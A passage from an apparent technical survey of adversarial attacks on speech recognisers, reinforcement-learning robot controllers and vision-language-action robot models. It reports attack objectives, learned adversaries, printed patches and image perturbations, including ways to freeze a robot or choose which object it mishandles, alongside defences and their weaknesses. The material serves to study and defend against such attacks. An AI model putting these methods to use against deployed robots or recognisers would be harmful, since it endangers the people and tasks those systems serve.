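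The budget limits the change to the features but not the difference between the two waveforms. An extra penalty on jumpy features and unnatural high frequencies keeps the result close to natural speech. The altered recordings scored 2.95 on an automatic quality scale, compared with 3.07 for the originals.

The researchers optimised every attack on the undefended Whisper-small, then applied it to defended versions, so the attacker knew nothing about the defences. The table gives word error rates on English speech.

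| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training (four kinds) | Low-pass filter | *WaveGuard* transformation | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| Strongest added-noise attack | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Resynthesised voice | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

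Adversarial training had nearly neutralised ordinary projected gradient descent but did little against the resynthesised voices, each of which took about ten seconds to produce on one graphics card. The *WaveGuard* figure is harder to interpret because the study scored transcripts and did not report how often the detector would have raised an alarm.

Adversarial training covers only a set of allowed perturbations, here small changes to each sample, and does not directly train the model to behave well outside that set. Two waveforms can sound identical even when their samples differ greatly. Listeners won't notice if a steady 1,000 Hz tone is delayed by half a millisecond, but every sample changes sign, so the difference between the two waveforms is twice as large as the tone. A vocoder makes many changes of this kind because it generates a new waveform instead of editing the old one.

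Training on resynthesised voices might close the gap, and TransferBreaker could conceivably help through its penalty on internal features, but the study tested neither.

### Which attacks the defences stop

On this evidence, speech defences are better at preventing attackers from producing a chosen transcript than at preserving the correct one. Against informed attackers, mel inversion and smoothing both made targeted attacks on DeepSpeech models audible, which is valuable for a voice assistant that acts on commands. It is not known whether they would do the same for current recognisers. Even a perfect detector would leave a flagged recording without a trustworthy transcript, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt captions or a search of recorded calls may not mind being detected.

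For those uses, adversarial training has the best results if the attacker adds noise to the waveform and can't see the private model. When attackers had full access to the model, untargeted attacks still caused more than one error for every two words. Smoothing reduced the damage from quiet attacks and only modestly lowered accuracy on unaltered speech, but its proof is too narrow and requires too much computation to guarantee that protection.

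## Misleading a robot controller by altering what it observes

A robot's wrong movement changes the situation it faces next, whereas a speech recogniser's error affects only the transcript. An attacker who alters what a robot observes can therefore plan a series of small changes whose damage builds up.

Many robot controllers are policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy, usually a neural network, observes the state of the world, such as a camera image or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that reflects how well the task is going. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase the total reward it can expect over a rollout:

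$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on under the policy. Researchers measure an attack by how much it reduces the total reward.

### One gradient step per frame

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. They trained the policies with the algorithms DQN, TRPO and A3C. Each policy took the last four frames as input and gave every possible action a probability or a score.

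A game frame has no correct label, so the researchers assumed the policy's preferred action was correct and used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely. DQN policies always take the highest-scoring action, and a tiny change to the frame rarely changes which action scores highest, so the gradient is almost always zero. The researchers therefore converted the scores to probabilities when computing the attack, but left the policy itself unchanged.

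In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 of the brightness range cut the game score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable. A change that small is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears when a program saves the frame in that format. The attacker would therefore have to alter the pixel values inside the program, just before they reach the policy.

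Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, one such perturbation drew a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Perturbations computed for one policy also worked against policies trained from a different random start or with a different algorithm. They became less effective as the attacker knew less about the target policy, but still lowered scores substantially in most games.

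Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested whether an attacker needs to alter every frame in Pong. Altering only every tenth frame had little effect, but computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. They also tried altering frames only when the policy's estimate of the state's value was high, which happens when it is close to scoring. Altering about 120 frames per game this way was far more effective than altering 125 evenly spaced ones.

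### The state-adversarial decision process

These attacks treat each frame as a separate image to misclassify. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the whole interaction as a state-adversarial decision process. This process has the usual states, actions, reward function $R$, discount factor $\gamma$, and probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It adds a set $B(s)$ of false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$.

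The policy chooses its action from the false observation $\hat{s}$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a car with a falsified GPS reading steers from its actual position as if it were at the false one. People don't look at joint readings, so the perturbation budget for them represents a plausible sensor error rather than what a person would notice.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst possible attack satisfies

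$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

The attacker picks the observation that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state under continued attack. If we start from any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and apply the equation repeatedly, the values converge to the correct ones, so a computer can find the worst attack exactly if the problem is small.

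Finding the best policy is harder under attack. In an ordinary decision process, some policy that looks only at the current state is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail under attack, using an example with three states arranged in a circle. The policy can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving from the first state or staying in the second or third, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

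| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack, when attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A policy can earn 100 from the second and third states only if it always stays there, because the attacker would show it any observation that could make it move on. But a policy that stays whatever it observes earns nothing from the first state, where choosing at random earns 50. So no policy is best from all three states. The proof covers only policies that act on the current observation alone, and does not show whether a policy with memory could do better.

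### Why the worst single action can be the wrong plan

Suppose a delivery robot has two movements left and normally receives a reward of 5 for each. An attacker can alter both of the robot's observations and can make it take any of the three first movements in the table.

| First movement | Reward now | Next reward if the attack stops | Next reward if it continues | Total if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
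| Straight on | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Stop | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Towards the stairs | 4 | 5 | −20 | −16 |

An attacker who wants the lowest immediate reward makes the robot stop, which leads to a total reward of 4. An attacker who also counts future rewards, but assumes the robot will then act normally, still makes it stop. Without further attacks the robot would steer away from the stairs, so turning towards them seems to be worth 4 + 5 = 9 and stopping only 0 + 5 = 5. Turning is the best choice only for an attacker who plans to attack again at the next step and push the robot down the stairs.

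The two strongest attacks in the 2020 paper lack this kind of planning. The maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that changes the policy's action most. The gradient of that difference is zero at the true observation, so the search needs random noise to start. The robust Sarsa attack first estimates, from the policy's behavior, how much total reward usually follows each action. It then uses gradient steps to find an observation that leads to an action with a low estimated total. These estimates are for a policy that acts normally afterwards, as in the table's column for an attack that stops, even though the attack will continue.

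### Training a network to attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim and the world together as one ordinary decision process. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The best policy for this process is the most damaging attack possible on the victim, though a trained network only approximates it.

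This attack uses gradients to train the attacker's network but needs none from the victim. The attacker must, however, run the victim many times and see its rewards. The table shows average rewards over 50 rollouts for undefended policies that control four simulated robots. The budget for changing observations was 0.05 to 0.15, measured after rescaling them to a common range.

| Robot | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
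|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the robust Sarsa attack nearly stopped the robot, while the learned adversary made it move backwards. The learned adversary's advantage was much smaller on Hopper and Walker2d, probably because an attack can reduce the reward little further once the robot has fallen over. Random noise of the same size reduced Ant's reward only to 5,261.

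Policies that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact policy for a small grid with traps. An attacker who could shift the observed position by one square drove the agent into a trap repeatedly. The same attacker had almost no effect on a policy that remembered past observations.

### Penalising changes of action

One defence trains the policy to act almost the same for every observation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues justified it in 2020 with a limit on the damage an attack can do:

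$$\max_s\big(V(s)-\tilde{V}(s)\big) \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$V$ is the value without an attack. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the action probabilities differ between two observations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the original constant $\alpha$ to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

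With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, up from 19,802. But total discounted reward lies between −100 and +100 times $R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if the action probabilities never differ by more than 1%. It gives a reason to penalise changes of action, but it rarely provides a useful guarantee.

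For a policy that outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ with random spread $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

Training either searches for the worst $\hat{s}$ or computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. The maximal action difference attack also maximises this movement, so the defence prepares the policy for that attack in particular. On Ant, a policy trained with the penalty scored 4,662 under that attack but 2,511 under the learned adversary.

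Simply attacking the policy during training had worked much worse. Hopper policies trained with attacks on half of all steps earned a reward of 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of training is difficult because perturbations compound over a rollout. A strong attack can therefore make the task impossible to learn, while a weak one teaches little robustness.

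The computed limits can also support a certified defence. On Pong, ten gradient steps with a budget of 1/255 took an ordinary DQN policy from the highest possible score, 21, to the lowest, −21. A policy trained with the penalty still scored 21 under attack, and the limits proved that no attack within the budget could change its action in any frame of the test games. On the more complicated RoadRunner, the proof covered only 47.5% of actions. Certifying single actions also does not guarantee the total reward, which Zhang and colleagues thought impossible to certify for most tasks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses that problem.

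### Training agent and adversary in turn

The 2021 paper also presents a defence against its attack. Training alternates between improving the adversary while the agent stays fixed and improving the agent against that adversary. Because memory had helped in the grid example, Zhang and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, which can use earlier observations. The table gives the reward without an attack, then under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

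| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| In turn | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| In turn, with memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| In turn, with memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

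Alternating training without memory was less robust than the penalty on all four robots, although the paper's text claims an advantage on Hopper and Walker2d. The combination was the most robust on all four. It also kept more of the normal reward than the penalty alone on Ant and HalfCheetah, but less on Hopper and Walker2d.

### Stronger tests in 2026

A badly tuned learned adversary makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. Some of these attackers combined planning with gradients, using a network to choose the action the victim should take and a gradient step to find an observation that would produce it. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from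 one defence to another, so testing only a few attackers can easily miss a weakness.

The same group's two papers test several defences in this way. One new method, Advis, estimates the reward under attack from ordinary rollouts, giving more weight to those whose actions an attacker could make more likely. It therefore doesn't need a second network. The other new methods treat robustness as a constraint. The designer sets the largest loss of reward an attack may cause, such as 20%, and training increases the penalty's weight whenever the estimated loss exceeds that limit. One version, RaC-SA, uses only the penalty on changes of action. Another, RaC-Radial, also penalises the policy when an attacker could make it choose worse actions.

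| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with fixed weight | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| In turn, without memory | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

The older defences failed almost completely on Walker2d, although the penalty still protected HalfCheetah well. Andam and colleagues retrained all the agents with their own code and a newer simulator, so the extra attackers may not explain the whole difference from the 2021 results. Rewards also varied widely between rollouts, with a standard deviation of about 2,100 for the figure of 401.

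Combining defences again improved robustness. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL, which favours actions with a good worst-case value, earned a reward of only 185 under attack by itself but 4,444 with the penalty added. Adding the penalty also lowered its reward without an attack from 6,403 to 4,800. Andam and colleagues derived new limits on attack damage that include both terms, which gives a theoretical reason for using them together. No method prevented large losses on Hopper, where even the most robust agent lost about 40% of its already reduced reward.

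Tests on this scale take a lot of computing time. Evaluating one method on one robot took about 1,382 processor-hours, far more than the two or three hours needed to train the agent. *RoAd-RL* (2026) and Andam and colleagues' software collect attacks and defences in shared libraries, which should at least save other researchers from rebuilding them.

### Agents that predict the world from images

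The four simulated robots in the 2021 paper received between 11 and 111 numbers describing their own bodies. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a different group, tested agents that take camera images as input and use a world model. Such an agent compresses each image into an internal state, learns to predict how that state will change, and practises on the sequences it predicts. It learns each task from reward, unlike robots that follow written instructions. The benchmark covers four agents of the Dreamer family and 20 simulated tasks, such as pressing a button, balancing a pole and walking.

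The attacker has full access to the agent and takes one or ten gradient steps on each image. Five losses aim at different parts of the agent:

- moving its action probabilities away from the normal ones;
- making its choice of action more random;
- lowering its estimate of the state's value;
- pushing its internal state away from the normal one;
- widening the gap between the state it predicted and the state it infers from the image.

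Lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 agent-task combinations, and making actions more random did the most in 28. The first result is surprising because a Dreamer agent uses its value estimate to learn, not to choose movements during a rollout. The damage presumably comes through the internal state, which the value estimate and the policy share.

Zhang and colleagues averaged each agent's performance over a range of perturbation budgets, on a scale where 1 means a perfect score at every budget. On the robot-arm tasks, the agents scored 0.63 to 0.93 under random noise and 0.39 to 0.66 under attacks on the predicted state, which were seldom the most damaging attacks. On one reaching task, perturbations made on one agent, Dreamer-InfoNCE, transferred to the other three and left them with an average score of about 0.23.

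The effect of the attack also depended on its timing. For the original Dreamer agent on four tasks, attacking the predicted state in every frame gave a score of 0.59. Attacking only the first half of a rollout gave 0.75, and only the second half gave 0.80. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to false information that stays in the agent's memory after the attack stops. But a robot that loses its balance early also has more time left to lose reward, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Attacking every fourth frame gave 0.95, which fits Kos and Song's finding that widely spaced attacks have little effect.

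JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, restored part of the lost performance when the attacker didn't know about them. Much of that benefit disappeared against an adaptive attack. The filters also blurred details that some tasks need, such as the thin pole in the balancing task.

All five losses work one image at a time. The benchmark does not include the kind of adversary that turned Ant and HalfCheetah around, which was trained over whole rollouts. Its scores may therefore overstate how well these agents withstand an attacker who plans ahead.

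## Printed patches against robots run by vision-language-action models

The controllers described so far learned each task from reward. A vision-language-action model instead takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm, so one model can attempt many tasks. An attacker can target such a model without touching its software by placing an adversarial patch, a picture whose colours the attacker has optimised, where the camera will see it. The patch can be conspicuous, so the attack budget limits its area instead of the change to each pixel.

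Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where researchers paste or render the patch into a computer-generated scene. Only a few studies have tested a patch with a real robot arm.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Most of these studies attack OpenVLA, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters. Two vision encoders turn the camera image into features, which are lists of numbers, and a small network adapts these for a language model, as in the audio-language models. The language model takes the adapted features and the instruction as input and outputs seven values. Three specify how the gripper's position changes, three specify how its rotation changes, and the last opens or closes it. The model selects each value from 256 equal bins covering the permitted range. The arm then moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

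Everything up to the bin probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker who has the model can compute how each pixel of the patch affects each movement.

### Three objectives for an attack on an arm

Choosing among 256 bins is a classification problem, so an attacker could use the standard method of raising the loss on the correct bin. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so if the model wrongly picks the next bin, the arm still goes almost exactly where it should. They proposed three other objectives.

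The first aims for the largest deviation. For each value $i$, the attacker finds the end of the range that is further from the correct movement, $y_i^{\mathrm{far}}$, and pulls the model's average prediction towards it:

$$L = \sum_i \Big(\sum_b p_{i,b}\,v_b - y_i^{\mathrm{far}}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{i,b}$ is the probability of bin $b$, and $v_b$ is the bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the correct position is 0.3, so the far end is 1, and the model initially gives the correct bin all the probability. The loss is then 0.49. If the patch moves a fifth of the probability to the next bin, the loss falls only to 0.489, whereas moving it to a bin at 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.336. The ordinary classification loss is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the correct bin.

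The second objective sends the gripper in the wrong direction. With $a$ for the correct change of position and $\hat{a}$ for the change under attack, the attacker minimises

$$L = \alpha\,\frac{\hat{a}\cdot a}{\|\hat{a}\|\,\|a\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|\hat{a}-a\|}$$

The first term is lowest when the two movements point in opposite directions, and the second shrinks as they get further apart. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts.

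The third objective is a targeted attack that makes the model output a movement the attacker chooses. It uses the ordinary training loss, with the attacker's value as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues chose zero, which tends to stop the arm from moving along the attacked axis.

The researchers optimised each patch over many recorded images and tasks, making it a universal perturbation. They also rotated and skewed the patch at random during optimisation, a form of expectation over transformation.

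### What the first patches did in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks. They ran each task 50 times, for 500 rollouts per suite, and placed the patch where it did not cover the robot or any object. They made some patches from LIBERO images and others from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of real robots. They call the second kind "physical", but tested it in the simulator too.

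The table shows results for attacks on the three position values, averaged over the four suites. Deviation is the error in the movement as a share of the largest possible error.

| Patch | Made from simulated images: failures | Deviation | Made from real recordings: failures | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Random noise | 28.3% | – | 28.3% | – |
| Plain misclassification | 99.5% | 11.4% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
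| Largest deviation | 100% | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 14.5% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| Chosen movement (zero) | 100% | – | 86.6% | – |

Plain misclassification was almost as effective as the best new objective when the patch came from simulated images, and reached a 99.8% failure rate when it attacked only the first position value. But the failure rate doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a robot that misses a bowl by a few centimetres counts the same as one that swings its arm across the table. The largest-deviation patch caused bigger errors than plain misclassification, which matter more for safety, and also transferred better from real recordings to the simulator. The wrong-direction patch caused fewer failures than plain misclassification in both settings, so the evidence for that objective is weak.

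The robot's failure rate depended on which movement the patch attacked. In the targeted attack, a patch made from simulated images and designed to hold one of the three rotation values at zero caused only 67.6% failures, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation. Among patches made from real recordings, the one that attacked the gripper value caused the most failures, at 88.6%.

### Features that different models share

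All the models attacked in these tests were versions of OpenVLA. An attack that targets bin probabilities may depend on how one model encodes its movements, and other models encode them differently. Later researchers therefore targeted internal features, hoping that different models had learned similar ones.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, call their attack UPA-RFAS. They compared the visual features of a surrogate model and a target model and found that a linear map from one set to the other explained about 65% of the variation. If $A$ is that map, $\Delta z$ is the change the patch causes in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ is the change in the target's, then

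$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the most that the map shrinks any direction and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the unexplained part can change. If the map never shrinks a change below half its length and $\varepsilon$ is 1, a change of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a change of at least 4 in the target. With a third of the variation unexplained, $\varepsilon$ may be too large for the guarantee to mean much in practice, but the inequality gives a reason to push the surrogate's features as far as possible.

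The main part of the loss does this, with one term for the size of the change and another for its direction. Two further terms increase the model's attention from the instruction to the patch and make the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" and "left". During optimisation, the program also adds a faint perturbation that counteracts the patch, so the patch has to rely on features that are harder to cancel. Lu and colleagues use this to imitate an adversarially trained surrogate with less computation.

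In simulation, a patch made on OpenVLA cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate descendant, from 98.25% to 5.75%. The best patch built with the earlier objectives cut it to 41.25%. When the patches were made from real recordings, the success rates were 40.25% and 65% respectively. The attack transferred much less well to π0, a Physical Intelligence model with a different design and training data, whose success rate fell only from 92% to 86%. Attacks on speech recognisers also transferred best to models derived from the surrogate.

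In one test, removing the feature terms raised the target's success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the attention term, the phrase term or the counteracting perturbation raised it by at most two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 400 rollouts. The change in visual features therefore seems to account for nearly all the transfer.

### Making the model mistake the patch for its arm

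Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although the objectives did not require this. They suspected this happened because the models were trained on too few kinds of robot and camera position. Lu and colleagues regarded the resemblance as overfitting, and their own patches do not look like joints.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite conclusion in *VLA-Hijack*. They argue that a model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement relative to an object, so a model that mistakes the patch for its arm plans from the wrong starting point. As evidence, they report that using an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm as the patch raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16% to 66.2%. Random noise raised it to 26.8%. The picture had little effect on the two other model families they tested.

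Their attack hides the real arm's features and makes the patch's features resemble an arm. With $z_j$ for the clean features at image position $j$, $z'_j$ for the features under attack and $W_j$ for a weight that is higher where the vision encoder pays more attention, they minimise

$$\frac{\sum_j W_j \cos(z'_j, z_j)}{\sum_j W_j} + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{arm}}$$

The first term makes the features differ from the originals, especially at the positions that matter most. The second, $L_{\mathrm{arm}}$, alternates between two targets for the patch, the average feature of the real arm and a set of words such as "robot" and "claw". The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Without the first term, the attack was barely better than earlier ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the model still attending to the real arm.

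They made a patch on one OpenVLA model and tested it on 11 others in simulation. The table gives average failure rates.

| Models | No patch | Best earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other OpenVLA models | 28.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Four UniVLA models | 5.1% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| Four CronusVLA models | 8.3% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The average over all 11 was 61.64%, compared with 37.53% for the best earlier patch. Most of the improvement came from UniVLA. CronusVLA, which uses several frames and predicts continuous values instead of bins, was much less affected. If every model depended on finding its arm in the same way, the attack should have worked on CronusVLA too, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

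Fu and colleagues report an even larger advantage for patches made from real recordings, with an average failure rate of 63.68% compared with about 18% to 21% for earlier methods. However, their version of the largest-deviation patch had a failure rate of only 36% on the four OpenVLA models, while Wang and colleagues had reported 100% for the same objective on the same kind of models. The two groups may have placed or optimised the patch differently, but Fu and colleagues' comparison probably understates how effective the earlier method is.

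### Choosing which object the robot will mishandle

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) attacked features near the other end of the model. Their surrogate was FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move. Just before it outputs movements, FastWAM holds 32 internal vectors. The attack makes these vectors with the patch, $h_p$, as different as possible from their values without it, $h$. It maximises either $\|h_p-h\|/\|h\|$, which measures any change, or $1-\cos(h_p,h)$, which measures only a change of direction. Neither measure specifies a particular wrong movement, so one patch can be used across tasks that need very different movements.

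The patch is a 25-centimetre square placed on the tabletop beneath an object in the task. During optimisation, the program draws the patch in correct perspective for two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the robot's wrist, and hides any part that an object covers. The results table shows success rates over 400 simulated rollouts per model, and its last column gives the range for the two versions of the attack.

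| Model | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | Best earlier patch | Object-linked patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 36% | 32.5–35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 81% | 56% | 36.75–41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 74.5% | 45% | 38.75–41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 55.25% | 49.25–50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 49% | 34.75% | 24.25–26% |

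Liu and colleagues rebuilt all the earlier attacks on FastWAM and put every patch in the same place. Under those conditions, UPA-RFAS cut π0's success rate to 49%, much further than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. Placement probably explains part of the difference, because even a random patch beneath the object noticeably lowered success. When Liu and colleagues moved their own patches to fixed spots elsewhere on the table, π0 succeeded in 50% to 82.5% of rollouts.

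Placement also determined which part of a task failed. In six tasks, the robot had to move two objects. When the patch was beneath the second object, only 2% to 3% of rollouts succeeded, but the robot had handled the first object correctly in 87% to 90% of the failures. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the patch, without computing a new patch. Liu and colleagues had optimised the patch on the suite that contained all six tasks, so it is less clear how well this works on tasks outside that suite.

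### A patch made from the start of a rollout

The attacks above use large collections of recordings. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one in 2024) asked what an attacker can do after watching only the first 10 to 40 frames of one rollout. The patch must then work, unchanged, on all the frames that follow.

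The attacker first decides where to put the patch. A vision-language-action model's attention map shows which parts of the image the model uses for each word of the instruction, and the attack selects the small square with the most attention in the last frame the model processed.

Two losses then determine the patch's colours. One moves the attention for nouns such as "bowl" as far as possible from where it was. The other bends the arm's path. The program tries 100 possible directions, fits a smooth curve through the path so far and its continuation in each direction, and picks the direction $d$ that produces the sharpest bend. With $m_t$ for the direction in which the model moves the arm at frame $t$ under attack, the loss over $K$ observed frames is

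$$L_{\mathrm{path}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos(m_t, d)$$

In simulation, the new attack's average success rate on OpenVLA was 81% with 30 observed frames and about 59% with ten. A largest-deviation patch made from the same 30 frames also averaged about 59%. The two studies' failure rates may not be comparable, because some of the figures for the older patches are hard to interpret. For example, one patch success rate is 12% on the suite of long tasks, but in the 2024 tests OpenVLA failed 46% of the time on that suite without any patch.

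Making a patch took about 50 seconds on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 6 to 13 minutes for an attack optimised over a whole rollout. Even 50 seconds is longer than many rollouts. The attacker sees only part of the task but needs attention maps and gradients from inside the model, so the attack does not work on a fully hidden model.

Simple image filters barely helped. JPEG compression lowered the average attack success rate from 81% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%. Both filters mainly remove fine detail, while a patch is a large object with strong colours. In 2024, Wang and colleagues had also found that their patches got past most of the four defences they tried.

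### Patches in front of real arms

The prefix attack also has the clearest results from a printed patch. Wang and colleagues (2026) printed an 18-centimetre square, mounted it on a stand in the workspace and ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm with an overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

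Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the group reports no trials with a random picture of the same size. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a random patch cut one model's success rate by a third, so some of the drop on the real arm may come from an unfamiliar, colourful object being in view.

In an earlier real-world test, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 100 trials of three kinds of task on another arm, using the largest-deviation patch. They report an attack success rate above 43%, compared with the 100% they reached in simulation. The real-world result is harder to assess because they give no failure rate for that arm without the patch. In the 2026 test, OpenVLA failed 28% and 42% of the time without a patch, so the 43% could include many ordinary failures.

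Lu and colleagues tried UPA-RFAS on a real robot whose model the attacker could not see. The robot failed every attempt under attack, wherever they put the patch, but they ran only a handful of trials. Liu and colleagues also report that printed versions of their patches disrupted a real robot. The evidence that printed patches can stop a task is therefore fairly good when the attacker has the model, but still thin when the attacker cannot see it.

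### Freezing the robot or changing its instruction

A robot can also cause harm by stopping, for example during surgery. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a model output a token that ends the robot's movements or stands for no action. Instead of adding a patch, the attack perturbs the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. The attack is purely digital, and the attacker needs the model's weights and access to the image before the model receives it.

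The attacker does not know what instruction the user will give, so the program alternates between two searches. One replaces words in 20 sample instructions with synonyms that make freezing less likely. The other adjusts the image until it causes freezing even with those instructions. On images from LIBERO, the average attack success rate was 95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0. Optimising the image for a single instruction gave 17%, 20.1% and 2.5%. Without the synonym search, the rates were still 93.4%, 70.1% and 49.1%, so most of the gain came from using many varied instructions.

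A frozen robot also makes the attacker's job easier because its camera keeps the same view. When an arm moves wrongly, a camera mounted on it moves too, and a perturbation made for the old view may stop working. The tests used only simulation benchmarks, so they do not show how long a real robot would stay frozen as people and objects moved around it.

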